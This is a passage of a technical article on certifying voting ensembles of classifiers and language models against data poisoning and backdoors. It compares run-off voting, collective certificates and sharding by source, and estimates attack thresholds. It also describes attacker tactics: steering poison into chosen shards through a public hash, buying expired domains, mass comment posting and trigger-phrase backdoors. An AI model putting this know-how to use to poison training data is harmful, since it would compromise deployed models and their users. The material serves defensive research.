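The table gives the percentage of test images that each method labels correctly and certifies against the stated number of added or removed images. The overlapping design has d = 16.

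| Dataset | Shards (k) | Changes | Plain vote | Run-off | Overlapping shards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 32.4% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 21.3% | 19.9% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 40 | 19.0% | 23.2% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 20 | 22.8% | 26.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |

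The run-off does better than overlapping shards in every row and takes a sixteenth as much training. The gains are small but real, since repeated training runs on CIFAR-10 with 50 voters differed by only about 0.2 points. But they don't save many voters. With 250 voters on CIFAR-10, the run-off certifies 17.5% of the images against 50 changes, while the plain vote certifies the same share against about 43, estimated from its results for 40 and 50. On MNIST, the run-off certifies as many images against 400 changes as the plain vote does against about 376.

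Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several models on each shard and averaging their scores, so each shard still casts one vote. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and 20 changes, 16 models per shard raised the certified share from 19% to 26%, and 32 models raised it to 47%. The second increase is hard to explain, because going from 16 to 32 models made almost no difference on traffic signs. The paper's largest claimed improvement over earlier methods, about 27 points, depends on this one configuration.

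### Why the limit of half the ensemble remains

None of this helps when the voters already agree. If all 501 voters choose the same answer, the run-off is also 501 to 0, and an attacker who controls 251 of them wins both rounds. With overlapping shards, each poisoned bucket can then flip the votes of all d models trained on it, so an ensemble with k = 501 and d = 16 has 8,016 voters but still certifies only about 250 changes.

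No other way of counting the votes can do better if it treats all answers alike. Suppose 500 voters all chose "hold", and a rule still returned "hold" after any 250 of them switched to "release". The rule would also have to return "release" if all 500 had chosen "release" and any 250 switched to "hold". But both attacks can produce the same votes, with the first 250 voters choosing "hold" and the rest "release", and the rule can return only one answer.

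A bank could treat the two answers differently by releasing a payment only when at least 451 of 501 voters agreed. A unanimous "hold" would then withstand 450 changed votes, but a unanimous "release" would withstand only 50. Whatever the threshold, the two numbers can't add up to more than 500, one less than the number of voters. Raising the threshold would therefore give more protection against wrongful payments but make legitimate ones easier to block.

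### Twenty voters trained on human preferences

Ghitu and Wicker tested the run-off on language models in their 20-voter experiment. The training data came from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people compared two answers to the same prompt. They trained an adapter for each voter on its shard using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

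The table shows first-token stability, the percentage of test prompts for which the first token of the answer provably stays the same. The first token matters because it often determines whether a model refuses a request ("Sorry") or complies ("Sure").

| Model | Method | 1 poisoned example | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain vote | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
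| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain vote | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain vote | 91.8% | 79.7% | 67.4% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 53.9% |

The run-off helps much more here than it did with images. One likely reason is that a language model often gives similar probabilities to a few suitable opening words, so a voter that doesn't choose the winning word may well rank it second. The run-off also lengthened the opening of the answer covered by the certificate. Against five poisoned examples, its average length grew from 1.4 to 3.7 tokens for OLMo-1B, from 1.3 to 3.2 for Gemma2-2B and from 2.1 to 4.5 for Qwen1.5-4B.

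But the run-off figures are probably somewhat too high. If 100% of answers were certified against one poisoned example for all three models, that would mean no test prompt produced a close vote. The theorem of Rezaei and colleagues covers budgets smaller than the number it computes, and that number is at least one for every answer, even when a single changed vote would reverse the result. If Ghitu and Wicker treated the number itself as a budget the answer withstands, every answer would count as certified against one poisoned example, as in their table. Their two versions of the validity theorem differ by one in the same way.

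If so, every run-off figure applies to a budget one smaller than the table lists. The run-off's 62.0% for OLMo-1B would then be for eight poisoned examples, where the plain vote certifies about 52%, estimated as the midpoint of its results for seven and nine. For Gemma2-2B, the run-off would certify 42% and the plain vote about 18%. The run-off would still be well worth using, especially since it needs no additional voters.

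Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, is much more secure than preference training. But their supervised voters chose tools, while their preference-trained voters wrote free text, which has many more acceptable openings. The difference may come more from the task than from the training method.

### Certifying many prompts together

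An attacker has to use the same poisoned training set for every prompt. The best voting models to corrupt for one prompt may be the wrong ones for another, and a collective certificate takes advantage of this.

Suppose an ensemble of five voters holds each of three payment requests by three votes to two. Voters 1, 2 and 3 vote to hold the first payment, voters 3, 4 and 5 the second, and voters 1, 2 and 4 the third. One poisoned example could reverse any one of these decisions. But no voter votes to hold all three payments, so one poisoned example can release at most two of them. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one payment stays held, but does not identify which one.

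Hash bagging, a 2022 method by Chen, Li and colleagues that limits how many voters each example can reach, came with certificates of this kind. Rezaei and colleagues note that these certify accuracy on a test set but not any particular answer.

Ghitu and Wicker extended the idea to validity. For each batch of 100 prompts, they used a computer to search for the set of voters whose corruption would do the most damage across the batch. The table shows first-token validity, the percentage of prompts for which the response provably can't be made to start with the same token as a known unsafe answer.

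| Model | Certificate | 1 poisoned example | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Single prompt | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| OLMo-1B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Single prompt | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Single prompt | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% |
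| Qwen1.5-4B | Collective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 92.6% |

The 99.0% for OLMo-1B should mean that, whichever nine voters an attacker corrupts, an average of at least 99 prompts in a batch of 100 avoid the unsafe token. But an attacker targeting a single prompt can choose the nine voters that matter most for it. The collective certificate gives that prompt no extra protection, so only the 54.8% is relevant.

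Ghitu and Wicker count an attack as failed if the poisoned model does not stand by its harmful advice later in the conversation, for example when the user asks "Are you sure?" This is reasonable for advice that a user will check, but a bank's poisoned assistant could do harm by releasing a single payment.

The collective certificate made little difference to stability at nine poisoned examples, raising the figure for OLMo-1B from 45.5% to 46.3%. A small gain is expected when the attacker controls nine of 20 voters, because the winning token has broad support on most prompts and almost any nine voters will include many that voted for it.

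By the same reasoning, the collective validity figures look much too high. At seven poisoned examples, the single-prompt certificates fail for 17.4% of OLMo-1B's prompts. Ghitu and Wicker describe these certificates as tight, so for each of those prompts, corrupting some set of seven voters must be enough to produce the unsafe token. An attacker could corrupt nine of the 20 voters at random and have them choose the unsafe token on every prompt. If seven well-chosen voters can overturn a vote, nine random ones overturn it at least 78% of the time, however the votes are split. The attacker would succeed on nearly 14% of all prompts, so a correct collective certificate could not exceed about 86%. For Gemma2-2B, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 73%, compared with the reported 95.5%.

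The cause may be an error in the optimisation problem. As printed, it lets the attacker change only voters that already choose the unsafe token, but according to the accompanying proof, an attacker can't use those voters. The stability version contains the same reversal and still gives plausible results, so the error may be only a misprint. Until someone repeats the calculation, the single-prompt figures are safer to rely on.

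### Proving that voters are harder to turn

Partition ensembles need so many voters mainly because the certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a voter. If an operator could prove that turning any voter takes at least q examples, an attacker with b examples could turn at most b/q of them, rounded down. The ensemble would need only

S ≥ (2⌊b/q⌋ + 1) / μ

voters. With q = 10, certifying against 250 examples would take 51 unanimous voters instead of 501.

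EnsembleCert, the label-poisoning certification method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, first computes for each voter how many labels in its shard an attacker would have to change to switch that voter to each of the other answers. It then finds the combination of switches that would change the ensemble's answer with the fewest changed labels. Switching a voter from the winner to the rival closes the gap between them by two votes, while switching it to a third answer closes the gap by only one but may take fewer changed labels. The search takes time that grows with the square of the number of voters.

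The bank's vote was five to two for holding a payment, so an attacker has to flip two voters. If flipping each one takes 30 changed labels, the attack needs 60, and the radius is 59 instead of one.

The difficult part is proving how many labels it takes to turn a neural network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves like a much simpler method, which compares each new input with all the training examples. For a choice between two answers, with labels y of +1 and −1, and with a strong enough penalty against fitting the data too closely, the prediction is the sign of

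Σ yᵢQᵢ

where Qᵢ measures how similar training example i is to the new input. The weights Qᵢ don't depend on the labels, so the attacker's best strategy is to change the labels that support the prediction most strongly. If four examples contribute 5, 4, 3 and −2, the total is 10. Changing the first label turns 5 into −5 and brings the total to zero, and changing the second brings it to −8. Two changed labels therefore reverse the prediction.

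On CIFAR-10, ten such voters certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels. Ordinary vote counting would need at least 439 unanimous voters to do the same. With 1,000 such voters, the median fell to 173. A single network trained on all the images certified some predictions against as many as 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set.

Levine and Feizi's 1,000 ordinary networks did better than either of these ensembles, certifying a median of 392 changed labels on the same dataset. Their median was also stricter, because it counted misclassified images as failures, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues included only correctly classified ones. EnsembleCert has greatly reduced the number of voters needed for a moderate radius, but it has not yet raised the best median.

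Its assumptions are far from the conditions of language models. The attacker can change only labels, and the images and the network that extracts features from them must be trustworthy. An attacker who writes a web page controls all of its text, and in pretraining each token is both a label to be predicted and part of the input for later tokens. The certificate is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has width w, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln w)/√w. The paper also certifies some ensembles of finite networks with a different, looser method. This method improved on ordinary vote counting, but it needed so much computation that it was tried only on small numbers of linear classifiers.

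Computing the certificates also takes time. On CIFAR-10, it took about five seconds per image with 50 voters and nearly two minutes with 500. CIFAR-10 has only ten possible answers, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

A bank could perhaps meet most of the conditions by training only a simple classifier on top of a trusted language model. Contractors would label a fixed set of payment requests "hold" or "release", and the certificate would give the number of wrong labels each decision withstands. The certificate would not cover attacks by a contractor who can also write the requests.

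### Counting trigger words

Some certificates are not based on the number of poisoned examples. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a defence for text classifiers, uses a hash to assign every word in the language to one of several groups. Each voter receives only the words of a text that belong to its own group, both in training and when it classifies a new text.

A trigger of three words can fall into at most three groups, so at least four of seven voters never receive any part of it, whether the attacker planted it in 250 texts or 250,000. If all seven voters agree, the trigger can't change the result.

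The drawback is that each voter gets only fragments of each text. With seven groups, a voter gets about a seventh of the words, which may be enough to recognise a complaint or a film review but not to write a sentence. A trigger of 15 different words would require 31 groups, leaving each voter about 3% of the text. The method also leaves the attacker's false labels in place, because the remaining words of a poisoned text go to the other voters with the same wrong label. The guarantee therefore covers the effect of the trigger but not of mislabelled examples.

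*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against backdoors by randomly changing the input text and the model's weights. Its guarantee is measured in edits to the text. The method needs no access to the poisoned training data, so it could suit an operator who has downloaded a pretrained base model and can't split its training data.

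### Counting sources

Suppose an attacker places 40,000 documents in a text corpus by buying ten expired web domains. If the operator assigns documents to shards one by one, certifying against this attack takes at least 80,001 voters. If the operator instead assigns them by a hash of the domain name, all the documents from one domain go to the same shard. The attacker can then corrupt at most ten voters, so 21 unanimous voters are enough.

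With a margin of half the votes, the ensemble needs 42 voters. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the earlier pretraining example among them gives each voter about 6.2 billion tokens, enough to train a model of about 310 million parameters. Its predicted loss is 2.9, compared with 2.1 for the single 13-billion-parameter model. Each voter is therefore considerably worse than the single model, but it can still write English.

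As with one shard per data supplier, the certificate holds however many pages the attacker changes on the ten domains. It also covers ten poisoned documents on ten otherwise honest sites, because its limit is on the number of corrupted shards.

The same idea is used in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without handing over their data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the participants into groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote among the models, so its certificate is measured in malicious participants.

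For web text, the saving depends on the attacker having few domains. An attacker who spreads 250 documents over 250 domains can corrupt 250 voters, and certifying against that takes 501 voters again. Posting comments on other people's websites has the same effect, since 250 comments that reach the training data could easily be on 250 different sites. The operator could refuse newly registered domains, but an expired domain that changes hands would still pass.

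The operator also has to decide what counts as one source. Many blogging services give each user a separate subdomain. If the operator hashes each blog's full address, an attacker can open hundreds of blogs and reach hundreds of shards. Hashing only the service's main domain prevents this, but it puts all the service's blogs in one shard, so the models trained on other shards learn nothing from them.

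Wikipedia causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. If it were kept whole, it would go to a single voter, and the others would have to learn its facts elsewhere or guess, which would lower the margin on many questions. Splitting it by article would spread the knowledge more evenly, but each poisoned article would count as a separate source, and an attacker might be able to alter hundreds of thousands of them. Giving every voter a checked copy would avoid both problems, but the certificate would hold only if no poison had survived the check.

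## Would a few hundred poisoned documents defeat a small ensemble in practice?

When all five voters in an ensemble agree, their answer is certified against only two added documents. The guarantee is this small because it must hold even if a single poisoned document can control a voter. Real attacks have needed tens of poisoned examples to install a backdoor in one model during fine-tuning, and about 250 documents during pretraining. A small ensemble may therefore withstand many more poisoned documents than its certificate covers.

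### An estimate from attack thresholds

Suppose that a voter gives the attacker's answer once its shard contains t poisoned examples, and that all the voters would otherwise agree. The attacker has to capture a majority of the S voters. An attacker who can choose the shards needs about

t × (⌊S/2⌋ + 1)

poisoned examples. If the poison lands in the shards at random, each shard gets a similar number, so few voters fall until there is enough poison for nearly all of them. The attacker then needs about

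t × S

| Voters | Certified if all agree | t = 50, chosen shards | t = 50, random shards | t = 250, chosen shards | t = 250, random shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 150 | 500 | 750 |
| 5 | 2 | 150 | 250 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 21 | 10 | 550 | 1,050 | 2,750 | 5,250 |

Only the certified numbers are guarantees; the others are estimates that could be too high or too low. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to control one model's vote, the smallest successful attack on a five-model ensemble takes between three and 750 documents, but nobody knows where in that range it lies.

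The estimate relies on the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset. If attacks needed a fixed percentage instead, each of five voters would fall to a fifth of the poison that a single model withstands, and capturing three of them would take only three-fifths as much. The ensemble would then be easier to attack than the single model. The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results suggest a much smaller change. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found

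success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Cutting n from 100,000 to 20,000 lowers the β needed for a given success rate by only about one. Their formula for GPT-3.5 gives a reduction of one or two.

The estimate also ignores what the captured voters write. The figure of 250 comes from a backdoor that makes a model write random tokens. Three captured voters would probably each write a different token, so two clean voters that agreed on a word would still win. An attacker would do better with a backdoor that makes every captured voter write the same thing, such as a command, but in the pretraining experiments commands were much harder to teach than gibberish. If three clean voters choose three different words, though, two captured voters that agree are enough to win, and the attacker needs 500 documents instead of 750.

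### Do the thresholds apply to small voters?

Researchers measured these thresholds on single models, and a voter may learn from its shard under quite different conditions. Changing the learning rate alone moved the threshold for GPT-3.5 from 90 poisoned examples to 20. An attacker who can choose which shards to poison needs to corrupt three of five voters, which would take 270 examples at the higher threshold and 60 at the lower.

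An operator with little data per shard will probably train each voter on its shard several times, which repeats any poisoned examples too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition helps an attack that teaches a model to answer in German after a trigger. Models trained once on 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples answered in German to 84% of prompts containing the trigger. With a tenth as many examples, each repeated ten times, the rate was 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another. If pretraining works the same way, 50 poisoned documents instead of 250 might be enough to compromise a voter trained on its shard five times, and 150 could defeat an ensemble of five voters.

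A voter with a small shard is also trained on less clean data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of fine-tuning, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. They suspect that earlier clean training makes a backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation for why.

Little evidence supports the estimate for very small shards. The smallest dataset used to find the fine-tuning thresholds had 1,000 examples, while each of the 500 voters in Ghitu and Wicker's largest ensemble had 100. If controlling a voter took 50 poisoned examples, controlling a majority of 251 would take 12,550, and poison would make up a third of every attacked shard.

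Better attacks could lower all these numbers, as the effect of document style on the command-running backdoors showed. An attacker might also prepare for a particular ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker assume an attacker who knows the model's design, the training data, its order and the training settings. The certificate requires deterministic training, so an attacker who also knew the random seeds could train exact copies of the voters in advance and search for the fewest documents needed to capture each one. The attacks behind the 250-document figure did not use such a search.

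### Keeping the assignment secret

The estimate of 750 documents assumes the attacker can direct each document to a chosen shard. This is easy if the hash is public. With five shards, the attacker can make small changes to a document until it lands in the right shard, which takes about five attempts on average.

The operator could prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash. Each poisoned document would then land in a random shard, and the estimate would rise from 750 to about 1,250. The gain is always less than a factor of two, because t × S is less than twice t × (⌊S/2⌋ + 1).

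A secret key doesn't raise the certified radius, which has to hold wherever the documents land. Three randomly placed documents still fall into three different shards out of five 48% of the time. The operator could instead calculate a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, and with many shards this would cover somewhat more poison. With 501 shards, for example, an attacker needs about 350 randomly placed documents to reach 251 of them. But that guarantee would fail if the key leaked.

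If the operator assigns web pages by domain, all the pages of one domain go to the same shard, so the attacker can concentrate poison without knowing the key. An attacker with 250 pages on each of four domains, or 1,000 pages in total, would reach at least three of the five shards 77% of the time.

### An attack on 20 voters

Ghitu and Wicker tested their 20-voter ensembles against an attack that Fu and colleagues published in 2024. The attack changed the preferred answer in about 10% of the preference pairs to mention one of four targets: immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They measured success by how much more often answers to triggered prompts mentioned the target than answers from a model trained on clean data did.

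They tested three models with each target at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The ensemble reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. For each model at the higher temperature, the table shows the target with the highest attack success against a single model.

| Model | Target | Success on a single model | Success on 20 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
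| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |

These are large reductions, against far more poison than the nine examples that 20 voters can be certified to withstand. But to keep the total computation equal, each voter trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000, so it is unclear whether the voting stopped the attack or the voters had not trained long enough to learn the backdoor.

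OLMo-1B trained on 80 examples per step, so each of its voters processed about 2,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and the single model processed about 40,000. If thresholds of 50 to 90 applied here, all 20 voters would have learned the backdoor, and their vote should not have stopped it.

Voting can also suppress a word that every voter has learned to use. If each voter mentions Tesla in half of its answers but at different points in the text, "Tesla" may rarely win the vote for any one token. This would protect against the attack, but it would also remove useful details that voters put in different places. Voting might not stop a poisoned tool call, where the harmful word has a fixed position.

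Voting also reduces randomness. The attack was more successful at the higher temperature on every model, rising from 34.2% to 48.9% for OLMo-1B and Tesla. An ensemble that picks the most popular of 20 choices behaves more like a model at a low temperature, so some of the improvement may come from the reduced randomness alone.

The control that needs the least compute is to train a single model on all the poisoned data for only 250 steps. If the attack's success rate on that model also fell to about 5%, the short training would explain most of the result. A more direct test is to train each voter for 5,000 steps on its own shard, then measure the attack's success on the individual voters and on their vote. If the individual voters showed the backdoor often and the ensemble rarely did, the voting would explain the ensemble's resistance. The published results include neither experiment. They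 also don't show how the ensemble would perform against an attack designed for it, such as one that puts all its poison into 11 of the 20 shards.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

The estimate treats each voter's threshold as fixed. However, in November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that some poison has almost no effect until a model also trains on clean data of the same kind.

In their main experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the data contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. That copy never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model gave German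 answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain the change. A model trained for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never rose above 4%.

The effect also appeared when the training answers came directly from a book. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer Michael with obsolete bird names from the 19th century. With 600 such examples, about 8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from that century. The share rose to 72% when they added 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use.

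They suggest that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the behaviour unclear. The number task and the name always occur together, and the model connects the German with the task, which does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the name, so the model learns to connect the German with the name instead. In a simple regression model of this explanation, the share of the behaviour that passes to the new model is

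1 / [ 1 + c/p + c/(a + qn) ]

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger.

This matters for ensembles because splitting the data changes n for each voter. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1), 1,000 poisoned examples in a shard with 20,000 clean ones pass on 39% of the behaviour. In a shard with 200 clean examples, the same 1,000 poisoned examples pass on only 12%. A voter with a small shard could therefore be harder to poison than a threshold from a large dataset suggests.

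Other measurements in the same study suggest the opposite. With 500 poisoned lists and 200,000 clean ones, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 0% and 2%. With 25,000 clean lists, they were 10% and 24%. Poison becomes less effective when most training batches contain none of it, an effect the regression model does not account for. An operator who split the larger dataset into eight shards could therefore make the attack easier, because the attacker could put all 500 poisoned lists into one shard with about 25,000 clean ones. A threshold from the full dataset would then overstate how much poison each voter can withstand.

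The finding may not apply to simple backdoors. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The classifier nearly always labelled new patched images of these digits as 7, with or without extra clean data. For digits that had never carried the patch in training, however, 9,000 clean images raised the attack's success from 9.8% to 60.5%. The language experiments used two small models, nearly always with adapters, and did not cover pretraining. The gibberish threshold could therefore still hold for small voters, but an operator can't assume this for every kind of attack.

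None of this affects the certificate, because the proof allows a poisoned voter to give any answer, whether or not clean data helped the poison. Any harmless-looking examples the attacker adds to strengthen the attack also count towards the certified radius.

### Is a small ensemble worth having without a larger certificate?

A small ensemble takes fairly little compute. If a developer splits 260 billion tokens among five voters, each gets 52 billion, enough for a model of 2.6 billion parameters. Training all five takes a fifth of the compute needed to train one 13-billion-parameter model, and running all five takes about as much as running that model. The scaling formula used earlier for pretraining predicts a loss of 2.32 for each voter, compared with 2.10 for the single model and about 4.4 for each voter in an ensemble of 501.

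In return, the developer gets an ensemble that probably resists known attacks better than a single model does. The certified radius of two leaves out most of this benefit because it is calculated as if one poisoned document could capture a voter, and no experiment described here has come close to that.

But for web text, five voters are unlikely to stop a determined attacker, even on the optimistic estimate. The attacker would have to place 1,250 poisoned documents instead of 250, which would raise the number of comments to post from about 6,300 to about 32,000. Automatic posting could probably still manage that, and an attacker who buys expired domains could place many more documents.

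The estimate is more useful when the operator can limit how much an attacker contributes. If no contractor may supply more than 200 fine-tuning examples, one dishonest contractor could still supply more than enough to backdoor a single model at a threshold of 50 to 90. If those 200 examples were spread at random over five shards, each shard would get only about 40, which is below that range. But a contractor who knew the hash could put about 67 in each of three shards. At a higher learning rate, 20 per shard might be enough.

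If each contractor's examples are kept in one shard, two dishonest contractors can corrupt at most two of the five voters, so a unanimous answer is certified against them without relying on these thresholds. But the voters may agree less often if the contractors supply different kinds of examples.

A stricter voting rule raises both the certified number of documents and the estimated number an attacker would need in practice. If the bank releases a payment only when all five voters agree, a unanimous "hold" is certified against four added documents instead of two, and the estimate for an attacker who can choose the shards rises from 750 to 1,250. The drawback is again that legitimate payments become easier to block, since an attacker needs to capture only one voter.

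An operator who still wants to use the estimate should measure t on the actual voters, by training one voter repeatedly with different known amounts of poison in its shard. With five voters, each trial takes a fifth of the compute needed to train the ensemble. The result shows how much poison the tested attack needs, and a better attack might need less. The result can help an operator choose between two designs with the same certified radius, but it is not a safe basis for deciding how many poisoned examples the ensemble can withstand.
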